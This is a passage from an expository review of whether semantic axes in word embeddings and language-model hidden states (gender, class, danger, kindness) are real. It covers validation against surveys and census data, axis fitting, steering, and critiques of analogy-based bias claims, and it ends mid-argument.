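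Park and colleagues then replace the ordinary dot product between two concept directions, because the model's predictions don't fix the angles between its output vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the change of coordinates involved. Multiplying every $\gamma$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}$ leaves every dot product $\lambda \cdot \gamma$ the same, so the model makes identical predictions. But the angle between two concept directions can change. If the gender direction is (1, 0), the English-to-French direction is (0, 1), and $A$ sends these to (1, 0) and (1, 1), their cosine goes from 0 to 0.71. An analyst who read the first cosine as "unrelated" and the second as "closely related" would be interpreting an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

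Their causal inner product removes the problem by making two concepts perpendicular whenever they can vary independently, as gender and language can. The version they use in practice is

$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^{\top}\, \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, v$$

where $\text{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. Its value doesn't change under any choice of $A$. It also links the two sets of vectors, so that a direction for reading a concept gives a matching direction for changing it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, credits it with unifying linear probes and steering in this way.

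Word2vec has the same freedom. Stretching the word vectors and compensating in the context vectors would fit the PMI table equally well but change the projections, so the assumption that context vectors are scaled copies of word vectors is important. Karkada and colleagues avoid the issue by using one vector for both roles. In ordinary word2vec, the projections depend partly on which of many equally good solutions training reaches.

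Other work tries to explain why language models develop directions. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the factorisation account to next-token prediction, where concepts appear as principal components of the training statistics. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues add the implicit bias of optimisation to the explanation. This bias is a training algorithm's tendency to find some solutions more readily than others that fit equally well.

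The formal linear representation hypothesis is narrower than its name suggests because its definition requires pairs of single tokens that differ in one binary concept, such as male–female. Truthfulness has no obvious pairs like this. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a well-known feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no natural opposite. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

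### Imperfect lines and circles

Even in theory, parallel differences are often too much to expect. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved the training of a simple linear network on data with two binary attributes, such as shape and colour. They measured the cosine between the circle-to-square difference among red items and the same difference among blue items. Under some symmetry assumptions, by the end of training this cosine reaches

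$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}$$

Here $\nu$ measures how strongly shape interacts with colour, relative to the effect of shape alone. It has one value for the inputs and one for the targets. The cosine reaches 1 only if one of these values is zero. If both are 0.25, it reaches only 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees.

Misalignment of this size noticeably increases classification errors. Suppose that, with perfect alignment, the averages of the blue circles and blue squares are four standard deviations apart along the direction learned from red items. By Yang and colleagues' approximation, a classifier trained on the red items then gets about 2% of the blue ones wrong. If the cosine is 0.6 and the spread is the same, the error rises to about 12%. Alignment is also imperfect in real networks. In a convolutional network trained on images of 3D shapes,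 the cosine levelled off well below 1. Word axes may have the same problem, since the difference between a man and a woman may not be the same for monarchs as for nurses.

Image models are a more extreme case. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested 46 vision encoders, which turn images into vectors. Within one kind of image, such as handwritten digits, the step from two to three had a consistent direction in every model. Between kinds, such as digits and raised fingers, the directions matched better than chance in only 46.9% of cases. The figure was 18.3% for the change from dry to wet and 81.7% for ancient to modern. Models with more consistent directions within each kind also tended to have more consistent directions across kinds, so better training may reduce this weakness. Language has an advantage here because the word "three" appears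 in descriptions of both fingers and digits.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent days of the week and months of the year as circles rather than lines. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions such as which month comes five months after November. A single axis represents a circle poorly. If the months are spaced at equal angles, April and October both fall at the midpoint of an axis from January to July, although they are on opposite sides of the circle.

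The exception turns out to have the same origin as the rule. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extend the co-occurrence theory from yes-or-no attributes to continuous ones. How often two months appear together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, so the table of month co-occurrences looks the same if every month moves forward by one. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves. For the months, the largest eigenvalues belong to the slowest wave, with one cycle per year, and its cosine and sine give month $m$ the coordinates

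$$\left(\cos \frac{2\pi m}{12},\; \sin \frac{2\pi m}{12}\right)$$

which is a circle. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve, from which a linear probe can still read the approximate date. These predictions matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia as well as the internal representations of language models. The circle even survived, with May left out, when Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another, because seasonal words like "ski" and "beach" preserve the order.

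Researchers still disagree about the exact shape. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) revisits the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B, using 6,720 prompts in which the day could be either of two, such as a flight that usually leaves on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday. Circles are still largely compatible with the view that axes are real structure, because they suggest that text statistics shape the geometry in a predictable way and that a straight line is the right summary for only some concepts.

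### Every context that separates the seeds

The PMI derivation also limits what an axis can mean. The dot product of man minus woman with a context word is a log ratio for every context word, whether or not the word relates to gender. "Beard" contributes to the direction, and so does "station", to the extent that people write "man the station". Similarly, in the attribute model, the difference between two seed words is the sum of the vectors for all the attributes on which they differ.

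Averaging over pairs fixes only part of this. Suppose "regulation" is eight times as frequent near "grandfather" as near "grandmother", but equally frequent near both words in nine other pairs. Its contribution to the average difference is 2.08 divided by ten, or about 0.2. Now suppose a newspaper mostly covers men's sport, so "quarterback" is eight times as frequent near the masculine word in all ten pairs. Averaging leaves its contribution at 2.08, as it would for a word like "beard" with the same ratio in every pair. The dominant principal component has the same limitation, because it captures whatever the pairs have in common. The direction is real in the sense that the corpus produced it, but the corpus doesn't separate what "man" and "woman" mean from what its writers chose to say about men and women.

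## The view that an axis is a measuring instrument to be checked against people

Sociologists want to study what writers chose to say about men and women. An embedding lets them study the associations of a huge number of writers at once, including those who died before anyone ran surveys. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans argue in *The Geometry of Culture* (2019) that analysts of culture will rarely want to debias an embedding, since it contains harmful stereotypes only because it accurately reflects a culture full of them.

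This position would hold even if the linear representation hypothesis were false, because it makes no claim about how a model works inside. It does require evidence that an axis's scores agree with something outside the text, such as survey answers or census figures. Each axis needs its own evidence, because a good gender axis doesn't guarantee a good class axis. Researchers have now run many such checks, and the results are very uneven.

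### A century of class and stereotypes

Kozlowski and colleagues studied how Americans' ideas about social class changed over the twentieth century. They trained one word2vec embedding per decade on Google Ngrams, a collection of short word strings from about 6% of all books ever published. For each axis, they took antonym pairs from five thesauri and averaged the differences between the paired words' vectors. The affluence axis, for example, uses pairs such as rich–poor and prosperous–bankrupt. Two of the thesauri were historical, to supply words like "penurious" for the early decades.

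They tested the axes before using them. In 2016 and 2017 they asked 398 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to rate 59 things, including occupations, sports, vehicles and first names, from 0 to 100 on class, race and gender. One question was how working class or upper class a steak is. They then correlated the average ratings with the things' projections onto the axes in three embeddings.

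| Embedding | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ngrams 2000–2012, word2vec | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Google News, word2vec | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Web pages (Common Crawl), GloVe | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The gender axis matches people's judgments very well. How well the race axis matches them depends heavily on the text used, and in the books it barely does. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest several reasons: the books include many technical reports, "black" and "white" are also colours, and converting the text to lowercase left five seed pairs instead of seven. They dropped race from their historical analysis, as this approach recommends when an axis doesn't match people's judgments well enough.

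Axes from historical text can rarely be checked against people of the time, but a 1958 study made one such check possible. The psychologists Jenkins, Russell and Suci published ratings of 360 common words by 30 college students on 20 scales, such as hard–soft. An embedding of books from the 1950s correlated positively with the students' ratings on all 20 scales and above 0.60 on six, including good–bad, kind–cruel, beautiful–ugly and true–false. The correlations were weaker on scales like rounded–angular, where the students had rated most words near the middle.

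Kozlowski and colleagues then measured the cosine between affluence and six other axes in each decade. At the start of the century, affluence was closest to cultivation and status. Education was only weakly related to affluence then, but by the 1990s it was the closest of the six. Affluence also leaned slightly feminine, the opposite of what men's higher incomes would suggest. Kozlowski and colleagues connect this to the economist Thorstein Veblen's account of wives and daughters as displays of men's wealth, and "perfume" and "jewels" do score as both rich and feminine in the 1900s. The explanation is plausible, but the method is weak here because researchers can count expected results as validation and unexpected ones as discoveries, and there is no survey from 1905 to check whether an unexpected result is an error.

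Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, used the census as their main check. Their score isn't a projection. They average the vectors of words for women into $f$ and of words for men into $m$, and compare a word's distance to each:

$$\text{bias}(w) = \|w-m\| - \|w-f\|$$

A positive score means that $w$ is closer to the words for women. The score still has an axis inside it, as WEAT does. Because a difference of squares factorises,

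$$\|w-m\| - \|w-f\| = \frac{2\,w\cdot(f-m) + \|m\|^2 - \|f\|^2}{\|w-m\|+\|w-f\|}$$

The numerator contains the dot product with $f-m$, the difference between the pole averages. If the denominator is similar for all the words, the score ranks the words much as an axis would. The other two terms move the zero point whenever $m$ and $f$ have different lengths, which is another reason not to treat zero as neutral.

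In the Google News vectors, this score accounted for half of the variation in women's share of occupations in 2015 ($r^2 = 0.499$, a correlation of about 0.71). Garg and colleagues repeated the test with embeddings of historical American text for each decade from 1910 to 1990. The relationship was weaker, with an $r^2$ as low as 0.123, but it held in every decade. A single line fitted to all decades had an $r^2$ of 0.236, compared with 0.298 for a model with an extra term for each year. They conclude that a given score corresponds to roughly the same share of women in every decade. Comparing decades requires this consistency, though the single line leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained. For ethnicity, which they represented with surnames, $r^2$ was 0.279 for Hispanic workers and 0.065 for Asian workers.

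Garg and colleagues also tested whether the score tracks stereotypes, which are beliefs, or census shares, which are facts about employment. They used the crowdworkers' ratings that Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected. Across the same occupations, the score had an $r^2$ of 0.655 with the stereotype ratings and 0.452 with the census shares. After they removed whatever the census share could predict from both the score and the ratings, the remainders had a correlation of 0.811. This is one of the best checks in the literature because it compares the intended interpretation with a specific alternative, and the results favor the intended one.

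The evidence for adjectives is much weaker. Garg and colleagues compared their embedding scores with human gender ratings of 230 adjectives from 1977 and 1990, and $r^2$ was only about 0.1. For stereotypes of Chinese people, which they compared with surveys of Princeton students from 1933 to 1969, $r^2$ was 0.146. Yet their most striking historical claims are about adjectives. They report that gender associations shifted more between the 1960s and the 1970s than between any other neighbouring decades, and that the adjectives most associated with Asian surnames changed from words such as "barbaric" and "monstrous" to words such as "passive" and "sensitive". Averaging over many adjectives cancels some of the noise, so these broad shifts are more believable than the position of any one word. Garg and colleagues also warn against dwelling on individual rankings.

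### Size, danger and the cost of cities

Cognitive scientists are interested in axes because the distance between two word vectors gives only a single number for their similarity, while people can judge dolphins and alligators to be alike in size and very different in danger. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, tested whether projecting word vectors onto an axis recovers such judgments. They ran 52 tests, each pairing a category with a feature, such as animals with size or clothing with wealth. About 25 people rated the items in each test. To build an axis, the researchers chose three words for each pole and averaged the nine differences between the vectors of words at opposite poles. For danger, the words were "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening" at one pole and "safe", "harmless" and "calm" at the other.

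The median correlation in GloVe was 0.47, and half of the correlations fell between 0.21 and 0.65. The correlation was 0.94 for first names rated by gender, but −0.15 for cities rated by cost and −0.12 for professions rated by indoor or outdoor work, so those last two axes did not match people's ratings. Grand and colleagues also computed pairwise order consistency, the percentage of pairs that the axis puts in the same order as people do. The median was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

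Disagreement among the raters explains little of this. When Grand and colleagues split the raters into two halves, the halves typically correlated at 0.94, and adjusting for the remaining noise raises the median only from 0.47 to 0.52. A few obvious extremes, like whales and mice, don't account for the successes either. Among the 32 significant tests, removing the ten most extreme items lowered the median correlation from 0.61 to 0.47, roughly in step with a fall in agreement among the raters.

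Their most useful result for anyone building an axis is that projecting words onto only one pole, such as the average of "large", "big" and "huge", gave a median correlation of 0.06. Closeness to "big" apparently reflects many things besides size, and subtracting "small" removes much of what the two words share.

The 0.94 correlation for names is less impressive than it looks. Grand and colleagues picked 20 common male names, 20 common female names and 10 unisex ones. With two groups that far apart, an axis can correlate very highly with the ratings even if it orders the names within each group at random.

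### Why gender does so much better than race

The makeup of the word list matters a great deal. In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) asked 247 people about 57 identities, such as nurse, senator, toddler and thug. The questions covered seventeen dimensions: Osgood's evaluation, potency and activity, plus age, gender, five racial or ethnic groups, and associations with seven institutions such as family and medicine. They compared the answers with twelve public embeddings, using several seed lists and five published scoring methods, and used three older surveys to check whether the results held up.

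The average correlation over all these combinations was 0.32. The scoring method hardly affected it, but a bad choice of embedding could lower it by up to 0.35. Seed words usually made little difference, though replacing "he" and "she" with the labels from the survey's own gender scale lowered the correlation by about 0.5. The largest differences came from what the axis was supposed to measure. Axes for gender and the institutions matched the survey well, while those for race matched it badly.

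Joseph and Morgan trace most of this to how much the identities differ in the survey. Across dimensions, the variance of the average ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with how well embeddings recovered the dimension. Simple arithmetic makes this unsurprising. If an axis score is the true value plus independent noise, its correlation with the true value is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}}$$

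If an axis's errors have a standard deviation of 1, its scores correlate at 0.89 with the words' true values when those values have a standard deviation of 2, but at only 0.45 when they have a standard deviation of 0.5. People see "sister" and "brother" as very different in gender, whereas most of the 57 identities differ much less in perceived race. Joseph and Morgan point out that a list of heavily racialised but ungendered identities might reverse the result.

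A validation figure therefore measures how well an axis performs on a particular list of words. Kozlowski and colleagues chose their 59 items to vary widely on class, race and gender. That is sensible for testing whether an axis works at all, but it overstates how well the axis will do on a list of ordinary words. Likewise, the low figures for race don't show that embeddings lack racial associations.

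Joseph and Morgan also checked individual beliefs by counting how often the axis ranked an identity correctly against others that people rated clearly higher or lower. Accuracy averaged 74.9% with the best combination of embedding, seeds and formula for each dimension. That figure is optimistic because they picked the best combinations with the survey results already available. Accuracy was nearly perfect for identities at the extremes and erratic in the middle. On the dimension for Black people, the axis ranked "thug" and "criminal" correctly in every comparison, but made errors with "liberal". Joseph and Morgan suggest that it may be safest to study only the most extreme results, which would rule out many of the finer comparisons that make axes attractive.

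### Fitting the axis to the ratings

If human ratings are the standard, an analyst could skip the seed words and look for the direction that best reproduces the ratings. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, tried this with a pointwise loss, in which each word contributes its own error:

$$J_{\text{point}} = \sum_i \left(w_i \cdot f - c\,\hat y_i - b\right)^2$$

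Here $f$ is the axis, $\hat y_i$ is the average human rating of word $i$, and the constants $c$ and $b$ convert ratings to the scale of the projections. If people rate tigers at 4.9 for danger and dolphins at 2.1, the loss is lowest when each word's projection equals its converted rating.

Axes fitted only to ratings worked badly. On the data of Grand and colleagues, they put 54% of pairs in the right order, compared with 64% for the seed axes. Erk and Apidianaki suspected overfitting, so they shuffled the ratings among the words and fitted the axes again. The new axes fitted the shuffled ratings perfectly in every case. With at most 50 words per category and 300 numbers per vector, an axis can fit even random ratings, for the same reason that a classifier can perfectly separate randomly labelled seed words.

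They therefore used both sources of information, adding the seed words to the training data with extreme ratings and a penalty, $1 - \cos(d, f)$, for straying from the seed axis $d$. Accuracy rose to 80%. The gain averaged 27.3 percentage points in the fifth of tests where seeds had done worst and 1.7 points in the fifth where they had done best. In GloVe, the combination was no better on formality and complexity of style, where seeds already did well.

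Neu, Dillon and Erk, in *Rating-based property axes*, replaced the pointwise loss with a ranking loss. Analysts mostly want the order of the words, so it penalises only pairs that are in the wrong order or too close together. With $y$ for a word's projection,

$$J_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{(a,b):\ \hat y_b > \hat y_a} \max\left(0,\; d - (y_b - y_a)\right)$$

where $d$ is now a required margin. Take a margin of 0.2 and a projection of 1.0 for dolphin. If tiger is at 1.5, the pair costs nothing. At 1.1 the order is right but the gap is too small, and the cost is 0.1. At 0.8 the order is wrong and the cost is 0.4.

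Neu and colleagues compared the methods on the Grand data, training on four fifths of the words and testing on the rest.

| Axis | Pairs of unseen words in the right order | Also counting pairs of one unseen and one training word |
|---|---|---|
| Seed words | 0.629 | 0.631 |
| Pointwise loss with seeds | 0.701 | 0.779 |
| Ranking loss without seeds | 0.703 | 0.797 |

The middle column gives the fairer comparison, because Erk and Apidianaki's 80% comes from the more generous measure, which includes words whose ratings were used to fit the axis. On unseen words alone, the improvement over seeds is about seven points, which is worthwhile but not dramatic. The two losses perform almost equally well, but ranking has the advantage of working without seeds.

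Without seeds, the ranking loss reached an average correlation of 0.789 and the pointwise loss 0.05 on 1,200 nouns that people had rated for aspects of animacy, such as the ability to think or move. Overfitting of the earlier kind can't explain this gap, because about 960 training words is far more than 300 dimensions. The pointwise formula is a more likely cause. If the program can adjust $c$ and $b$ as well as $f$, setting all three to zero makes the pointwise loss zero without learning anything. This doesn't work for the ranking loss, because a zero axis adds the full margin to the loss on every pair. Ordinary linear regression, which predicts the ratings from the vectors, would avoid the problem too. So the pointwise loss's failure probably doesn't show that ratings alone are too little to find an axis.

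Fitting an axis to human ratings, however, makes it harder to check the axis against people. A seed axis is built without ratings, so its agreement with people is independent evidence. A fitted axis has to be tested on words, or preferably surveys, that were not used in the fitting. Erk and Apidianaki also note that the method suits cognitive science better than social science, where the annotators' own biases may be part of the problem. The method also can't be applied to readers in 1910, because their ratings can no longer be collected.

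### Thirty-two axes inside language models

Most of these checks used static embeddings. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, applied the same approach to hidden states, which connects it to research on steering. Their human data come from a modern repeat of the 1958 survey, with the same 360 words. A roughly representative sample of the US population, 1,750 people, gave an average of 24 ratings per word on each scale. The repeat kept the 20 old scales and added 16, mostly social ones such as free–unfree. Kozlowski and Boutyline dropped four scales that nearly duplicated others, which left 32.

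They tested two Llama models, with 3 and 70 billion parameters, and two Qwen models, with 1.7 and 32 billion. To get a vector for "army", they gave each model four short prompts, such as a request to define the word, and averaged the hidden states over all the tokens and then over the prompts. They took the hidden states from a layer 30% of the way through the small Llama model and halfway through the large one. They used the same prompts to get vectors for ten antonym pairs, and averaged the differences between the paired vectors to get each axis.

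All 32 axes correlated with their own scales in both Llama models, with correlations ranging from a little above 0.3 to above 0.8. The smaller model did slightly better than the larger one, and the Qwen models gave similar results. These correlations are at least as high as those typical for static embeddings, although a direct comparison is unreliable because the words and scales differ.

Kozlowski and Boutyline then looked at how the axes relate to one another. In the survey, words that people rated as beautiful also tended to get high ratings for goodness. The cosine between two axes in the models strongly predicted the correlation between the corresponding survey scales. The axes were also far from independent. Their top three principal components accounted for more than 45% of their variance in the small Llama model and more than 33% in the large one, compared with about 9% for any three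 components if all 32 axes were perpendicular.

For the scores of the 360 words, as opposed to the axes themselves, the figure was over 70%. The two figures can differ because the correlation between scores depends on how the words scatter as well as on the angle between the axes. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the word vectors, the correlation between scores on axes $a$ and $b$ is

$$\frac{a^\top \Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{(a^\top \Sigma\, a)(b^\top \Sigma\, b)}}$$

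Suppose two axes are $a = (1,0)$ and $b = (0,1)$, so their cosine is zero. If the words' scores have a variance of 5 on each axis and a covariance of 4, their correlation is $4/5 = 0.8$. Perpendicular axes can therefore rank words similarly, and an analyst who checks only the cosine between two axes can badly underestimate how much their scores overlap.

The three main components of the axes span a similar subspace to the three main components of the survey. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, because there are only 32 axes to match and three free dimensions on each side. When the components were compared one by one, only the first, which runs from bad to good, matched closely.

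Finally, they steered the models. They asked whether a word such as "piano" was, for example, more soft or more hard, and recorded the probability of each answer. Then they repeated the question while moving the hidden state $w$ of "piano" along a different axis, such as ugly–beautiful:

$$w' = w + 0.33\,\|w\|\,\hat f$$

where $\hat f$ is the axis scaled to length 1. They changed only the tokens of the rated word, and not the position where the model produces its answer, so steering couldn't simply force a particular answer out. Moving words along one axis changed the answers on others, in proportion to the cosine between the two axes.

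Part of this is geometry. A step along $\hat f$ changes the projection on another unit axis $\hat g$ by

$$(w' - w)\cdot \hat g = 0.33\,\|w\|\cos(f,g)$$

whatever the model does with it. The empirical finding is that the answers follow that change. Later layers therefore respond to something along these directions, which is more than a measuring instrument requires and is some evidence for a functional role (other steering experiments test this more directly). The effects in the 70-billion-parameter model were about a tenth as large. Steering on the intended scale was also much weaker there, so Kozlowski and Boutyline attribute the difference to the larger model's resistance to steering and not to more independent concepts.

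### Is it kindness, or just goodness?

The correlations between axes are a finding about meaning, but they also weaken the evidence that each axis measures what its name suggests. Suppose people's kind–cruel ratings correlate at 0.9 with their good–bad ratings, and an axis correlates at 0.8 with the good–bad ratings but contains nothing specific to kindness. The axis will still correlate at about 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 with the kind–cruel ratings, so a researcher who had named it the kindness axis would report a successful validation.

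This worry is plausible. Kozlowski and colleagues name good–bad, kind–cruel, beautiful–ugly and true–false among their best scales in the 1950s data, and the last three are closely related to the first. In the language models, too, the good–bad component matches the survey best.

Psychologists deal with this by testing discriminant validity, which means that a measure should agree with its own concept more than with neighbouring ones. For 32 axes and 32 scales there are 1,024 correlations, and each axis should predict its own scale better than it predicts the other 31. Kozlowski and Boutyline have the data for this but report only how well each axis predicts its own scale. A stricter version asks what is left after removing general goodness. For an axis $k$, its own scale $s$ and the good–bad ratings $g$, the partial correlation is

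$$r_{ks\cdot g} = \frac{r_{ks} - r_{kg}\,r_{sg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{kg}^2)(1-r_{sg}^2)}}$$

Two kindness axes can correlate equally well with kindness ratings even if only one of them measures something specific to kindness. Suppose both axes correlate at 0.75 with the ratings, and the ratings correlate at 0.9 with goodness. If the first axis correlates at 0.8 with goodness, its partial correlation with kindness, controlling for goodness, is only 0.11, so it is a mislabeled goodness axis. If the second correlates at 0.6 with goodness, its partial correlation is 0.60, so it measures something specific to kindness.

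Perfectly accurate axes would be correlated, because people's ratings are. The match between cosines and survey correlations is what we would expect from 32 accurate axes, but 32 axes that each contained the right amount of general goodness and little else would produce roughly the same match. They would also produce roughly the same steering result. If every axis includes a good–bad component, pushing toward "beautiful" also pushes partly toward "good", which will change answers on every scale with an evaluative side.

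The same ambiguity affects substantive findings. An influential theory in social psychology holds that stereotypes of a group's warmth and competence are unrelated or even opposed. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* (2022), a review article, describes a study by Kurdi and colleagues that projected 20 social groups onto a friendly–unfriendly axis and a smart–dumb axis. The two scores were positively correlated, as they were in implicit association tests. This could mean that the theory is wrong about the associations in language, but the same result would appear if both axes mostly measured approval, since "friendly" and "smart" are both compliments.

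The problem is more serious for some scales than for others. Kozlowski and colleagues recall that when Osgood's team deliberately chose scales with unrelated meanings, the three famous dimensions captured a fairly small part of the variation. Features such as size, wetness and temperature are less evaluative than kindness or beauty. Grand and colleagues found that a single difference vector had an average cosine of 0.53 with the others for the same feature and 0.095 with those for other features. The low average between features is reassuring, although an average near zero can hide some strongly aligned pairs if others point in opposite directions.

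Some direct evidence also suggests that axes can separate related concepts. In the Google News embedding, opera scores as upper class and white, bluegrass as white but lower class, and jazz as upper class and Black, and the survey respondents agreed. A single hidden dimension of prestige couldn't produce that pattern. Neu and colleagues compared several animacy axes with human ratings of how intentional the actions of 138 verbs are. The ratings correlated at 0.29 with the axis for goals, at 0.19 with both the axis for thought and the axis for similarity to a person, and not significantly with the physical axes. The correlations fall in the expected order, but 138 verbs are too few to distinguish 0.29 from 0.19.

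Kozlowski and colleagues give the best example of why the extra step is worth taking. In the early twentieth century, the education axis pointed weakly toward affluence. When they held cultivation fixed in a regression across words, the sign changed. Of two equally cultivated words, the one with the stronger link to education tended to score as slightly poorer. Education seems to have been associated with affluence only through its association with cultivation. By the 1990s it had a strong link to affluence independent of cultivation, which the cosine between the education and affluence axes could not have shown.

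## The view that axes mostly reflect the analyst's choices

Many analysts check an axis only by looking at the words at its two ends, without comparing it with surveys or census figures. If the words fit the label, they keep it. Sceptics object that almost any axis would pass this check, because subtracting one vector from another always gives a direction, every direction has some words at its extremes, and people can find a theme in almost any short list.

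In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) trained word2vec on eleven weeks of *New York Times* articles, computed an axis from random word pairs and ranked the vocabulary along it. The words at one end were "likelihood", "eurozone", "incentive", "downturn" and "setback", and those at the other were "photographed", "tales", "hood", "garcia" and "danced". An analyst could easily call this an axis from economics to the arts. The scores were also about as strong as those on an axis from gendered pairs, with cosines from 0.36 to −0.59 compared with 0.50 to −0.42.

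Axes built from arbitrary words can also separate their own seed words very well. When Antoniak and Mimno picked groups of related words at random, an axis from "mile", "yards" and "feet" to "example", "instance" and "explanation" scored close to the maximum on their measure of how far apart the two groups are.

### Analogies and the search rule

The sceptics' case started with analogies, the most famous evidence that axes are real. In the king − man + woman example, with all vectors scaled to length 1, the program looks for the word $d$ with the highest value of

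$$d \cdot v_{\text{king}} + d \cdot (v_{\text{woman}} - v_{\text{man}})$$

The first term measures a candidate word's similarity to the starting word, and the second measures its position on the gender axis. The starting word scores far higher than other words on the first term, so most programs exclude the input words as answers.

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed this rule. The answer was then the starting word ("king" in the example) in 93% of cases, and the word that the formula adds ("woman") in another 5%. This is expected when the two seed words are similar, because the difference between their vectors is short. "Man" and "woman" have a cosine of 0.77 in the Google News embedding, so their difference has length $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.77} \approx 0.68$. If this difference is perpendicular to "king", the sum still has a cosine of 0.83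 with "king", and few other words will be that close to the sum.

Linzen then tested how many analogies a program could solve without adding the offset. Returning the nearest neighbour of the starting word solved 70% of the singular-to-plural analogies, because the nearest word to a singular noun such as "banana" is often its plural. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it solved 45% of them. Across all fourteen categories, however, the full method solved about 60% of the analogies, while returning the nearest neighbour solved about 24%. The full method beat every such baseline in every category, so the offset does contribute something.

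When the questions were reversed, accuracy on common capitals fell from 90% to 53%, even though going from Greece to Athens uses the same offset as going from Athens to Greece, with the sign changed. An analogy score therefore depends on both how consistent the offset is and how crowded the region around the answer is.

The search rule matters even more when researchers use analogies to find bias. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) used the Google News embedding to complete "he is to doctor as she is to". The usual rule excludes the input words, so "doctor" is impossible and the answer is "nurse". When they allowed the input words, the answer was "doctor". The answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" also changed, from "homemaker" to "computer programmer".

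This shows that the original answers were weak evidence of bias, but it doesn't show that the embedding is neutral. Without the rule, the program also answers "king" to "man is to king as woman is to", and accuracy on the standard analogy test drops from 74% to 21%. Since the test without the rule misses the difference between a king and a queen, it can't be relied on to detect a stereotype about doctors.

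Bolukbasi and colleagues generated their own list of analogies with a different method, which looks for pairs of words whose difference is parallel to the seed difference. It requires the two words to be no farther apart than a threshold, which they set at 1. Nissim and colleagues varied this threshold and the size of the vocabulary for "man is to doctor as woman is to":

| Vocabulary | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 1.2 |
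|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | doctors | nurse | woman |
| 50,000 words | doctors | midwife | woman |
| 100,000 words | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 500,000 words | gynecologist | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

No setting is obviously correct, so an analyst could report a stereotype or its absence from the same embedding.

Analysts also choose which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by Thomas Manzini and colleagues that reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". Manzini's team had reversed the query by mistake, and the program had actually returned "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". In a later version of the paper, one reported answer had an average rank of 7,172 among the program's answers. If a reversed query can support the same hypothesis as the correct one, the support comes from the analyst's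 choice of answers.

### What remains of the homemaker analogy

Zhang and colleagues argue that "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" comes from word similarity, not gender bias. Because "man" and "woman" are so similar, the answer has to be a word close to "computer programmer". "Homemaker" has a cosine of 0.50 with it, while random pairs of words average 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.11. They also note that "man is to apple as woman is to" gives "apples". Using "man" and "woman" as the first pair solved 22% of 550 analogies unrelated to gender, including 76% of the plurals.

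Zhang and colleagues' explanation is incomplete. Similarity to "computer programmer" explains why "homemaker" is a candidate, but it explains why "homemaker" won only if no permitted word is more similar, and they don't show that. For example, "software engineer" might have a similarity of 0.60 and a gender term of −0.05, for a total of 0.55. "Homemaker", with a similarity of 0.50 and a gender term of 0.15, would then win with 0.65. Gender would have decided the winner, even though similarity accounted for most of the winning score. The analogy is consistent with bias but is a very poor measure of it.

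They make the same objection to the automatically generated analogies. A distance threshold of 1 means a cosine of at least 0.5, and they conclude that the method "is simply returning word pairs with a high similarity". The results don't fit this description. Selecting by similarity alone from the roughly 350 million pairs in the 26,377-word vocabulary would mostly give plurals and near-synonyms, but the list included queen–king, sister–brother and convent–monastery. Bolukbasi and colleagues had ten crowdworkers judge each of the top 150 analogies. At least half of the workers considered 72 to be gender-appropriate and 29 to reflect a gender stereotype.

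Agreement from half of the workers is a lenient standard, and a list generated from a random seed pair would have been a useful comparison. At least 49 of the 150 analogies got neither label. Still, 72 reasonable gendered pairs are far more than chance would produce. Analogies are fairly good evidence that many gendered pairs share a direction, but they are unreliable evidence about any particular stereotype.

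### How large a score is by chance

Bolukbasi and colleagues reported a DirectBias of 0.08 for occupations and took this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial component along the gender direction. That figure needs to be compared with the score for a random axis, which would also be above zero because a random direction is never exactly perpendicular to every word.

The squared entries of a unit vector add up to 1, so if no coordinate is special, each contributes $1/d$ on average in $d$ dimensions. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) uses this argument to show that the cosine between two random directions has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The average absolute cosine is slightly smaller:

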